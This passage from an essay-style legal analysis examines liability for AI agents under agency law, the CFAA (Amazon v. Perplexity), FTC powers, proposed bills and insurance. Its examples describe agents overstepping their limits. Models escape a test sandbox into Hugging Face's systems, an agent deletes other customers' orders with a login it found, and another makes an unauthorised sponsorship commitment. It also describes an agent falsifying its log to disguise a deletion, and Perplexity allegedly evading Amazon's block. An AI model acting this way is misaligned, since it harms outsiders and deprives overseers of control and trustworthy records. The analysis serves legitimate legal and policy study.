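The gap exists only if the court treats the software as a legal agent. If the court treats it as a tool, the order is the firm's own act and the supplier doesn't need a warranty of authority. The danger is that a court mixes the two approaches, letting the firm rely on the limits of an agent's authority while the supplier loses the claim against the agent personally that normally accompanies those limits.

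The company that provides the agent usually does not give the warranty, because section 6.10 applies to a person who purports to contract for another, and a provider whose software merely transmits a customer's order does not purport to do that. The argument that a provider gives the warranty would be stronger against a platform that placed orders in its own name "on behalf of" its customers.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

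An agent can follow its principal's instructions exactly and still use a website against the owner's wishes. The leading American case on whose permission counts is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which concerns an AI shopping agent.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a web browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. At a user's request, the Assistant can find and buy things on Amazon through the user's own password-protected account. According to Ropes & Gray, a law firm, Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products would not have permission to do this. Perplexity also declined to have the Assistant identify itself in its requests, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update to evade it within 24 hours, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues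 Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal hacking statute at issue in *Van Buren*, and a similar California statute. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a company bringing a civil CFAA claim must prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond it, that the defendant obtained information as a result, and that the access caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

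On 9 March 2026 Judge Chesney, of the federal district court in northern California, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She accepted that the Assistant acted with the users' permission but held that Perplexity also needed Amazon's. eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access* reported that the order barred Perplexity from using AI agents to enter Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way. The order never took practical effect, because the Ninth Circuit paused it around 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

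Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power ran a rival social network and used its members' Facebook accounts, with their consent, to promote itself. Facebook told Power to stop, but it continued. The court held that Power needed permission both from the users, who controlled their data, and from Facebook, which stored that data on its servers. It compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and carries a shotgun into the bank. The bank can turn that person away even though the friend gave them permission to open the box.

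If that reasoning extends to AI agents, a website can withdraw an agent's permission regardless of what the user wants. Even if the firm properly authorised its purchasing agent, with a narrow token and a clear instruction, the provider could be breaking a criminal statute if one of the suppliers objected.

### The user's access or the company's

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. It concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, "with the help of the Assistant", and so did not decide whether the access was permitted.

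The decision depended on how the Assistant works. When a user asks for an item, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. Those servers send back instructions for navigating the site, and the browser on the user's computer then makes the request to Amazon. The court found that Perplexity "does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers" at any point.

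The court considered these facts together with the wording of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the judges' reasoning that "whoever" means a person and that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The Assistant therefore could not be the one accessing Amazon's computers, and Perplexity's machines had not contacted them, which left the user as the one who accessed them. Perplexity had compared the user to a shopper whose Safari browser fills in the address and card number at checkout.

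*Power Ventures* remains good law. The later court observed that the *Power Ventures* judges had assumed without discussion that Power had accessed Facebook, and had spent most of their analysis on permission. It also considered *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), about a browser extension. The table compares these designs.

| Design | What reached the website's servers | Who had access under the CFAA |
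|---|---|---|
| *Power Ventures* | Messages that Power's own systems caused on Facebook | Power, by assumption |
| *BrandTotal* | Nothing from the extension, which copied data the user's computer had already received | Not the extension's maker |
| Perplexity's Assistant | Requests from the user's browser, following Perplexity's instructions | The user |
| An agent on its provider's own servers | Requests from the provider's machines | Undecided |

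The court applied the rule of lenity, which resolves ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution as accomplices for asking an agent to shop. The claim under the California statute failed for the same reason as the federal one, although the California statute defines access more broadly. The judges were also unimpressed by the harm Amazon said it would suffer without an injunction, such as the risk that the Assistant would not pick the best price for a customer.

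The ruling concerned only whether Amazon was likely to win, on the evidence so far. The court said it was not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort. ZwillGen, another law firm, notes that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had acted without authorisation or whether Amazon had shown the necessary $5,000 loss. A company that exercised more control over its agent might count as having gained entry itself.

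A test that depends on which machine sends the request is also an odd way to address overreach. The same user could ask two agents to buy the same paper from the same shop, and only the agent running in its provider's data centre would put its provider at risk under the CFAA. The test now gives providers a legal reason to run agents on users' own computers, where agents often have the most ambient authority.

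### Contract terms and later rulings

If the user is the one who accesses the website, its operator may bring claims against the user. In comments published with McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking or other claims against Perplexity's customers. The court partly addressed this in a footnote, saying that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. The firm, as the account holder, agreed to its suppliers' terms, so it should check them before it sends an agent to their websites.

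Contract claims can succeed even after a hacking claim fails. Ropes & Gray cite the case of hiQ, which collected public data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit held that this was not access without authorisation, but a district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

Amazon asked for a rehearing in August. It argued that the ruling weakened website owners' power to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents", according to a summary by the legal news service MLex (2026). The court denied the request on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

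*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon then filed an amended complaint, on 21 September, alleging that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicts a statement it made to the Ninth Circuit. The August ruling rested on the record about how the Assistant communicates, so new evidence on that point could reopen the question of access. Constantin adds that Amazon's latest moves rely more on contract law than on hacking law.

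Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, the evening before. Amazon customers saw a notice saying that an unauthorised AI agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that passwords go into secure storage, where the agent can use them without seeing them. Secure storage would protect the passwords from theft, but it doesn't address Amazon's main complaint that it never agreed to deal with the agent.

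### A presumption of authorisation

*Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) proposes that courts presume an agent carrying out its user's task shares the user's right to enter a website, wherever the software runs. The website could rebut this presumption by showing that the agent's provider used a particular session for its own purposes. For example, if the Assistant logged in to buy paper and also copied the customer's order history to improve Perplexity's advertising, the user's permission would no longer protect the copying.

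The proposal takes its "necessary or incidental" test from the law of actual authority. Wu also relies on *Van Buren*, where the sergeant's improper purpose did not make his search a crime under the CFAA. On this view, a user with a valid password doesn't become a trespasser by choosing a browser that the website's owner objects to. Even Perplexity's alleged evasion of Amazon's barrier would not matter, because Amazon aimed the barrier at the software and left the customers' passwords valid.

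That last step is the most doubtful. *Van Buren* left open whether limits other than a password can count as barriers under the statute, as Wu acknowledges. A website may also have good reasons to distinguish between a customer and the customer's software. For example, a faulty agent with thousands of users can place thousands of wrong orders before anyone notices, while a customer who misreads a page places only one.

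A website also can't see the user's instruction, so it will struggle to show that an agent departed from it. Wu replies that the website can examine the requests that reach its servers and obtain the rest of the evidence during the lawsuit. This may work against a provider that systematically harvests data, but it would be slow and expensive for a shop that wants to know whether one strange order matched the customer's request.

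The test classifies an agent's conduct as serving either the user's purposes or the provider's. The purchasing agent served neither when it deleted forty other customers' orders. Under the presumption, the provider would probably still be covered by the firm's permission, because nothing connected the deletions to any project of the provider's. That may be the right result for a criminal statute, but it means the presumption does little to resolve cases of misalignment.

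### When nobody meant to break in

In the Perplexity case, somebody wanted the Assistant to enter Amazon's website, but no such person was behind a break-in that became public in July 2026. OpenAI was testing some of its models' hacking abilities in what should have been an isolated environment when the models got out and gained access to the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) calls this perhaps the clearest example so far of a fully autonomous intrusion into another company's systems, since no person appears to have directed the individual steps.

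*AI models are escaping their cages*, from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that a human who did what OpenAI's models did to Hugging Face would have committed a felony. But the CFAA requires the defendant to have accessed a computer intentionally. Even its provision on accidental damage requires the unauthorised access to be intentional. The models cannot commit a crime because they are not persons, and no one has shown that the people at OpenAI intended their software to enter Hugging Face.

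The August ruling went in Perplexity's favor because Perplexity lacked the access, though its customers had the intention. OpenAI was itself the user of its models, so it would be easier to establish that OpenAI was the one with access, but the intention is missing.

Alston & Bird distinguishes three situations. If someone tells an agent to break into a system, the agent is the instrument, and the person's intention is enough to establish the necessary state of mind. If someone gives a vague instruction to an agent with known hacking abilities, liability may depend on how foreseeable the break-in was. If an agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could have anticipated, a prosecutor will have difficulty proving the necessary state of mind.

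Prosecutors can sometimes rely on wilful blindness, which treats a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. A company that ignored repeated warnings, switched off safety controls or knowingly gave an agent excessive permissions would be more exposed to liability. But foreseeability is a concept from negligence, and a company can foresee a risk without intending the result or deliberately avoiding knowledge of it. A court that treated "they should have known" as proof of intent would be stretching the statute, which the Ninth Circuit refused to do for Amazon.

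Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, testified about this problem at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on rogue AI around the start of October 2026. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ohm agreed an autonomous agent's actions are not independent of its creators. But Ohm said that neither civil nor criminal hacking law is well equipped to extend liability to what agents do, and he pointed to the CFAA's requirement of intentional access. A June 2026 executive order directs the Department of Justice to prioritize prosecuting AI-enabled hacking, but it does not change the elements of the crime.

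Hugging Face would have trouble bringing a civil claim under the CFAA, which has the same requirement. A negligence claim looks more promising because it requires only a lack of reasonable care. A company that deliberately tests how well its models can hack would struggle to argue that hacking was unforeseeable, and in California it could not use the models' autonomy as a defense. Hugging Face would still have to show that the containment fell short of a reasonable standard for a kind of test few companies have run, and that negligence law covers its losses.

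### The Federal Trade Commission's position

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against unfair practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC does not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in.

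On 25 September 2026 its chair, Andrew Ferguson, told a Reuters event that existing law should apply to AI agents and that it was too early for new statutes. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Ferguson regards human-like language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability for what they caused. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?"

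That is a good answer to a company that blames its chatbot for a false promise. It is less helpful for the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody told the tool to do what it did. Holding the company responsible in that case requires some other legal ground, such as a failure to contain the tool.

The FTC seems to be looking for that. By 30 September, news reports had confirmed a formal investigation of OpenAI, its competitor Anthropic and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls on agents, the handling of consumers' data and incidents in which agents acted outside their test environments. Its existence does not establish that anyone broke the law.

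Ferguson has opposed such action before. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, arguing that the agency had not shown the substantial injury that section 5 requires. The FTC later cancelled the order under his leadership. Unlike the Rytr case, the recent incidents involve actual intrusions, but the agency would still need to link them to consumer injury. Even if it succeeded, Hugging Face might receive no compensation, because section 5 gives private companies no right to sue.

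Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to imply a de facto federal standard under which companies will need tamper-proof records of who authorised each task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced. A remark at a conference can't create that duty, but the firm would want such records anyway if supplier A sued over its forty deleted orders. Without them, it would struggle to show why the agent had a login to every customer's account.

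## How liability should be assigned

Under present law, supplier A may have to absorb the 8,000 euros it spent repairing forty customers' orders. A better rule would compensate the supplier, which never chose to take the risk, and make somebody who could have prevented the accident pay, to reduce such accidents. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) discusses the idea that liability should fall on whoever could avoid an accident at the lowest cost. Compensation and prevention can conflict, because that party may have no money to pay the supplier.

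In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that AI agents mostly resemble traditional products and that tort law needs only limited changes, though many scholars think agents are too unpredictable for existing law. Proving that an agent caused a loss is like proving that poor treatment harmed a patient who might not have recovered anyway, and courts already handle such cases. Herbosch proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect. He also distinguishes people who choose to rely on AI, such as the owner of a self-driving car, from people who don't, such as a hospital patient who doesn't know AI is involved. The firm is like the car owner and supplier A is like the hospital patient, so a rule that suits one may not suit the other.

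### Three simple rules

The firm could be liable for whatever its AI agent does, as an employer is for its employees' wrongs, but without the exception for employees who leave their work to pursue their own ends. The firm chose to use the agent, profits from its work and decided what access to give it. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) mentions a chief executive who acted as if this were already the rule. When his AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices, he honoured those prices and kept testing the software to prevent further errors.

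This rule makes the firm liable even though it often can't fix what went wrong. Gabison and Xian point out that users may struggle to tell whether an agent is defective, and may be unable to change how it works even if they find a defect. Charging them for a flaw in the model makes agents more expensive to use without directly making the model safer. Defenders can reply that the firm can recover the money through its contract with the developer, or switch to a better agent, while the supplier gets paid without having to work out whose software failed. That reply is good for a large company but poor for a small shop, which has to accept the developer's standard terms.

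Alternatively, whoever was careless could pay. Gabison and Xian observe that the care a principal owes depends on the risk. An agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials needs closer supervision than one that books a holiday. A discussion draft called the Trump America AI Act would similarly require both developers and deployers (those who put an AI system to use) to take care to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

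But the supplier gets nothing if everyone took reasonable care. Even if somebody was careless, the supplier may be unable to prove it because the evidence is inside another company's software. Gabison and Xian expect that when a system is very opaque, courts might decide that the harm "speaks for itself" and infer carelessness from it. This solves the problem of proof, but they acknowledge that it turns negligence into strict liability, which applies however careful the defendant was.

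A third rule would make the developer liable for actions an agent takes that nobody requested. The main argument is that a developer can fix a fault in an agent's behaviour once for all its customers, while each customer would have to guard against it separately. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 proposal summarised by the Senate Judiciary Committee, would move in this direction by applying product liability law to AI systems and letting private parties sue their developers.

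Developers object that they don't know what access their customers will grant. An agent's tendency to delete things might waste an hour of one customer's time and put another out of business, so a developer can't easily set a price that covers the risk. Customers who never pay for accidents may also stop protecting their passwords. Gabison and Xian suggest that developers and users should divide the risk by contract once the law has made clear who is liable by default. A developer could then charge more to cover a customer who gives the agent an administrator's login, or refuse to cover that customer at all. The contract wouldn't bind supplier A, but it would settle who finally bears the cost.

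A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit concerned with AI risk, would prevent some of these bargains. It makes developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, exempts deployers and users, and voids contracts that force others to cover the developer's losses. This makes sense for catastrophes, which an ordinary customer could neither prevent nor pay for. Extending the ban on such contracts to an 8,000-euro accident would remove a useful way of making customers careful.

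### Dividing liability by control

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, would divide liability according to who controlled the step that did the harm. The proposal draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who treats intentions as parts of plans that rule out other options. Someone who plans to take a train at 8 p.m. can't rationally also plan to be at a concert then. On Bratman's account, people act together only when their plans are compatible, they adjust to one another, and they all know this. AI agents imitate such cooperation well enough for users to relax their oversight, though Yao doesn't claim that agents can share a plan in Bratman's sense. His conditions help locate where the imitation failed.

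Yao connects these breakdowns to factors that tort law already uses. If an agent picked a method its user never endorsed, the court should look at control and authorisation. If a person acted on an agent's bad advice, it should look at reliance. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Yao holds lawyers responsible for checking their sources, but would shift some liability to a developer whose product presented invented cases as real ones without a warning. If the agent abandoned the task, the important factor is deviation. Yao gives foreseeability less weight because the fact that failures of this general kind are foreseeable doesn't show how to divide the blame among several parties.

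To classify a harmful step, a court would consult the agent's log and ask four things:

- whether the user had set an overall goal
- whether the recorded subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step
- whether the step was within the permissions granted
- whether the agent crossed a high-risk boundary without confirmation, for example by doing something irreversible or affecting an outsider

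If the agent took an unauthorised step towards the user's goal, Yao compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor and generally isn't liable for the contractor's methods. The developer or deployer that failed to limit what the agent could do would be liable instead. If the agent was pursuing a new aim (a "frolic"), the user would not be liable and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design, so the victim could still sue someone.

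This test can fail if the agent falsifies its log. Suppose the purchasing agent deletes a customer's orders for some purpose of its own and records the subgoal "remove duplicates". The log then connects the deletion to the firm's goal, and the court mistakes a frolic for a poor choice of method. Yao's test has some protection against this because a court can also check which permissions the agent had and whether anyone confirmed the step. Other systems can record those facts. The mistake would still matter, since the supplier would lose the benefit of strict liability.

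The comparison with a contractor also understates the firm's control. A firm that issues credentials decides much of what its agent can do, whereas someone who hires a plumber doesn't choose the plumber's tools. Yao partly allows for this by reducing what a user can recover after knowingly giving an agent blanket authority to pay or sign contracts. The same reasoning should apply when a firm issues a needlessly broad login and an outsider is harmed.

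### Four cases

Each of these rules depends on who could have prevented the harm. Desai and Riedl's 2026 article is useful here because it treats agency law as a list of harms to avoid and looks for precautions in software. Services can limit the requests they accept, developers can train agents to be loyal, and agents can explain their plans in advance so that users can stop the bad ones. These precautions don't compensate supplier A when they fail, but a court has to know which ones were available before it can decide who should have taken them.

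Five parties could have acted in the cases below: the office manager who uses the purchasing agent, the firm that deploys it, the developer, the issuer of the credential and the service that accepts it.

1. **Within the instruction and the credential.** The agent buys the week's supplies from supplier A for 480 euros when supplier B charges 420. The firm never told it to compare prices.
2. **Outside the instruction but within the credential.** The firm sets a limit of 500 euros but gives the agent a company card that allows 5,000. The agent orders made-to-measure chairs for 3,000 euros.
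3. **Outside the credential, using another that the agent found.** The agent's own login covers only the firm's orders. It finds the old stock-planning login in a shared folder and deletes forty other customers' orders, which costs supplier A 8,000 euros.
4. **Within the instruction but outside the credential.** The agent's token expires an hour early, so the bank refuses a permitted order for paper. The firm pays a copy shop 400 euros to print its conference programmes.

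The table applies the four rules to these cases.

| Rule | Overpriced supplies | Chairs | Deleted orders | Refused order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principal pays | Firm | Firm | Firm | Firm |
| The careless party pays | Firm | Firm, perhaps with the developer | Developer, firm and supplier A in shares | Whoever set the wrong time |
| The developer pays for acts nobody asked for | Firm | Developer | Developer | Firm |
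| Division by control | Firm | Developer, with a share for the firm if it gave blanket authority | Mainly the developer | Firm, since the agent did nothing harmful |

The office manager could have prevented the overpayment at no cost by adding "buy from the cheapest" to the instruction. The bank and the supplier had no reason to refuse the order, so the firm should bear its own loss. The answer changes if the developer secretly took a commission from supplier A, because a clearer instruction might not have helped and the developer could have prevented the loss by refusing or disclosing the commission.

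In the chair example, the firm could have lowered the card's limit in a few minutes. If the bank offers no lower limit, it could prevent many such losses by adding one, although a firm that knows this can use a prepaid card. The developer could easily have made the agent ask before exceeding the 500-euro limit, which was in its instructions. The supplier could have telephoned, but had no particular reason to. The firm should therefore pay the supplier and recover part of the money from the developer, so that the firm has a reason to lower the card's limit and the developer has a reason to make the agent ask.

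Yao recounts a *New York Times* report that Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao thinks that a general request for access shouldn't authorise a commitment of that size, and that whoever supplied an agent that had no spending cap or confirmation step may be liable.

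Liability for the deleted orders is the hardest to assign. Supplier A issued the stock-planning login and could have cancelled it with almost no effort when the project ended. The firm could also have deleted the file, but cancelling the login was easier. However, firms and issuers have to find every forgotten credential in advance, as PocketOS failed to do, whereas a developer can build one rule into its software so that agents use only the credentials assigned to them. Liability should depend on who can most easily prevent the whole class of accidents, because everyone has to choose precautions before knowing which accident will happen. The developer should therefore bear the largest share. The firm's share should grow if it ran the agent with an employee's full access to the network, because that would make the developer's rule easy to get around.

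Nobody outside the firm lost anything when the bank refused the order for paper. If the bank's software converted the deadline wrongly, the bank could have prevented the error most easily, and if an employee mistyped it, the firm could have. The developer should contribute to the firm's loss only if the agent failed to report the refusal in time for someone to act. If the agent had instead ordered the paper on invoice from one of the three suppliers, the firm should have paid for it, because it had authorised the purchase. Using somebody else's login to place the order would be different, because permission to buy paper doesn't cover that.

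No single rule handles all four cases well. The best arrangement is probably to let an injured outsider recover in full from either the firm or the developer, and have those two divide the cost afterwards. Lawyers call this joint and several liability. Courts already use it when they can't separate the causes of a loss, according to Gabison and Xian. A second model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would authorise it among the companies that contribute to an advanced model.

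Suppose a court assigns 60% of the 8,000-euro loss to the developer, 20% to the firm and 20% to supplier A for leaving the login active. The supplier could collect the remaining 6,400 euros from either of the others. If the developer had gone bankrupt, the firm would pay the 6,400 euros, four times its own share of 1,600. That is hard on the firm, but it chose the developer, and the supplier had no say in that choice.

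### The cost of a broad token

How much should a firm spend on narrowing its tokens? Take some invented figures. Narrowing one token costs 200 euros, and leaving it wide adds a 0.5% chance of a 150,000-euro loss. The expected loss is

0.005 × 150,000 = 750 euros.

Under the *Carroll Towing* formula, leaving the token's scope wide is careless because narrowing it costs 200 euros, less than the expected loss of 750 euros. A firm with 1,000 such tokens would save 200,000 euros by leaving them all wide, but should expect about five accidents costing 750,000 euros in total. If outsiders bear those losses and can't recover them, the firm keeps the full saving.

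The burden of narrowing the token includes more than the 200 euros of an administrator's time. If the narrower token would also block legitimate orders, at a cost of 600 euros, the total burden is 800 euros and the wide token is reasonable. A firm could prove this by showing that it tried a narrower token and real work stopped. A court should still consider cheaper intermediate steps, such as removing only the permission to delete other customers' orders, which might cost 20 euros and prevent most of the expected loss.

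In practice, nobody knows that the probability is 0.5%. The formula is still useful, because it gives the probability at which narrowing starts to be worthwhile:

200 ÷ 150,000 ≈ 0.13%, or one in 750.

A court then only has to decide whether the added risk was above or below one in 750. But to be 95% confident that the risk was lower, someone would need about 2,250 comparable uses of the wide token without an accident. A firm with 50 tokens will never have that many, but a developer with thousands of customers might.

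If the evidence is missing, a supplier suing for negligence will probably lose, because it has to prove its case. Under strict liability, the defendant bears the uncertainty and so has a reason to investigate. This is a strong argument for strict liability when the developer has the accident records and the victim can't get them. Strict liability also gives firms a reason to limit the size of a possible loss, which is often easier to know than its probability. If the token could cause a loss of at most 20,000 euros, even a 0.5% chance of that loss would mean an expected loss of only 100 euros, less than the cost of narrowing the token's permissions further.

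### Records as evidence or as a defence

To help courts settle such cases, Yao would require whichever company controls the recording to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, actions, approvals and permissions. Because that company is often the one most likely to be sued, it is tempted to record little or to lose records that would hurt its case. Yao would therefore let courts assume that missing records were unfavourable to the company, or require it to disprove the claim. Courts should not hold missing records against a small firm whose agent came without a recording feature, since the developer controlled that choice.

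Some lawmakers have considered giving documentation more weight than this. VentureBeat (2025) reported that the proposed RISE Act would conditionally shield AI developers from liability and require them to disclose information about how they train and specify their models. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), a developer would meet the bill's safety requirements by agreeing to be bound by the European Union's, although agreeing to follow those requirements doesn't show that the developer has followed them.

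Credentials would have the same problem if they became a defence. The firm could issue a token marked "office supplies only, 500 euros" and leave a 5,000-euro card in a folder the agent can open. A defence that required only such a token would make matters worse, because the firm could protect itself just by issuing one and would gain nothing by enforcing the limit.

Courts would do better to treat credential records as evidence than as a defence, even if a legislature restricted the defence to limits that a service enforced across every credential the agent could reach. A firm might prove that such a limit was enforced with records of test orders that the service refused. But if the limit was in force and harm still occurred, the limit must have allowed the harmful act. The court would then have to ask whether the firm should have set a tighter one, which is the ordinary question of negligence.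 The best argument for a defence is that small firms need to know in advance what is enough. A presumption of reasonable care that the victim could rebut would meet most of that need.

Recorded approvals need similar caution. Yao would let the firm's share of the blame increase if the office manager knowingly switched the agent to an autonomous mode, provided the warning was specific and matched the risk. Switching modes wouldn't excuse the developer for every serious act that followed. A record of the manager's two-hundredth click that day is weak evidence that anyone considered the order, because of consent fatigue.

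### Two proposals in Congress

The AI AGENT Act would regulate authorisation and records for agents that consumers use for shopping and similar tasks. Senator Mark Warner released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced it in July as bill number 5051, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Large online platforms would have to admit authorised agents "on the same terms as a user", the central issue in *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Tech Policy Press puts the threshold for a large platform at 50 million US customers or subscribers, so the rule wouldn't apply to the firm's three suppliers.

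In return, the bill would require agents to operate under user authorisation that is documented, limited in scope and revocable (The Regulatory Review, *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An agent could not pass on its authority without the user's express, specific and revocable consent, according to a summary of the June draft from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026). A shopping agent, for example, would need that consent before giving a helper its authority to buy. The Federal Trade Commission could remove providers from a register for repeated violations, and no contract could waive the duties.

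Removing a provider from a register would not compensate anyone, but an agent's records could help settle who should pay. The June draft requires agents to record their actions in real time and give the records to the user, unless the user has told the agent to delete them. This exception could entitle the user to destroy an outsider's best evidence of overreach. Requiring the provider to keep a sealed copy for a fixed period would protect outsiders better, but it would somewhat reduce the user's privacy.

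The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer outlined on 19 November 2026, deals with liability more directly. A discussion draft followed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, write that the Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This is close to the rule that developers should pay for acts nobody asked for. It would probably help supplier A with its deleted orders, but not the firm with its overpriced paper, because the firm is the principal, not a third party.

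The chair order is a less clear case. The firm didn't intend it, but the supplier wanted the sale, so it's odd to call the order an action against the supplier. The final text will also have to specify whose intentions count. If only the developer's do, a developer might be liable for an act its customer ordered. The bill is aimed at companies that build the most advanced models, but a different company may have built the purchasing agent and decided whether it asks for confirmation. If the missing confirmation step caused the loss, making the model's developer pay would put pressure on the wrong company.

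As of early December 2026, the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. In the sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer says they are still seeking comments on the text. Representative Lori Trahan's separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and members will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

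### Insurance

A liability rule does little for a victim if the liable party can't pay, and it may not change that party's behaviour either. Suppose the firm with the wide token has assets of only 30,000 euros. Since it can't lose more than that, the 0.5% risk gives it an expected loss of at most 150 euros, which is less than the 200 euros it would spend to narrow the token. Compulsory insurance would compensate the victim and could also correct the incentive. If the insurer charged 750 euros more to cover the wide token, the firm would save 550 euros by narrowing it.

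Insurers have begun to sell policies for these risks. Yao cites HSB, part of the reinsurance group Munich Re, which announced AI liability cover for small businesses in March 2026. Yao also notes that existing policies may already cover some claims. Product liability insurance might cover harm from an agent that chose a harmful method, and professional liability insurance might cover bad advice, but covering an agent that abandoned its task might require an addition to the policy. Yao proposes lower premiums for systems with confirmation steps and good records. Without such conditions, insurance could make firms less careful, because the insurer would pay for their accidents.

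An insurer that covers thousands of firms can also collect the accident data that a single firm lacks and use it to estimate the probability in the negligence calculation. But it has to check that limits are enforced, or it will give discounts for limits that exist but aren't enforced. If thousands of its customers use agents built on the same model, one faulty update could produce all their claims in the same week, which rarely happens with ordinary office accidents. Spreading the policies across many small firms wouldn't protect the insurer from that, so it would need to limit how much of its business depends on any one model, or buy reinsurance from a company that had done so.
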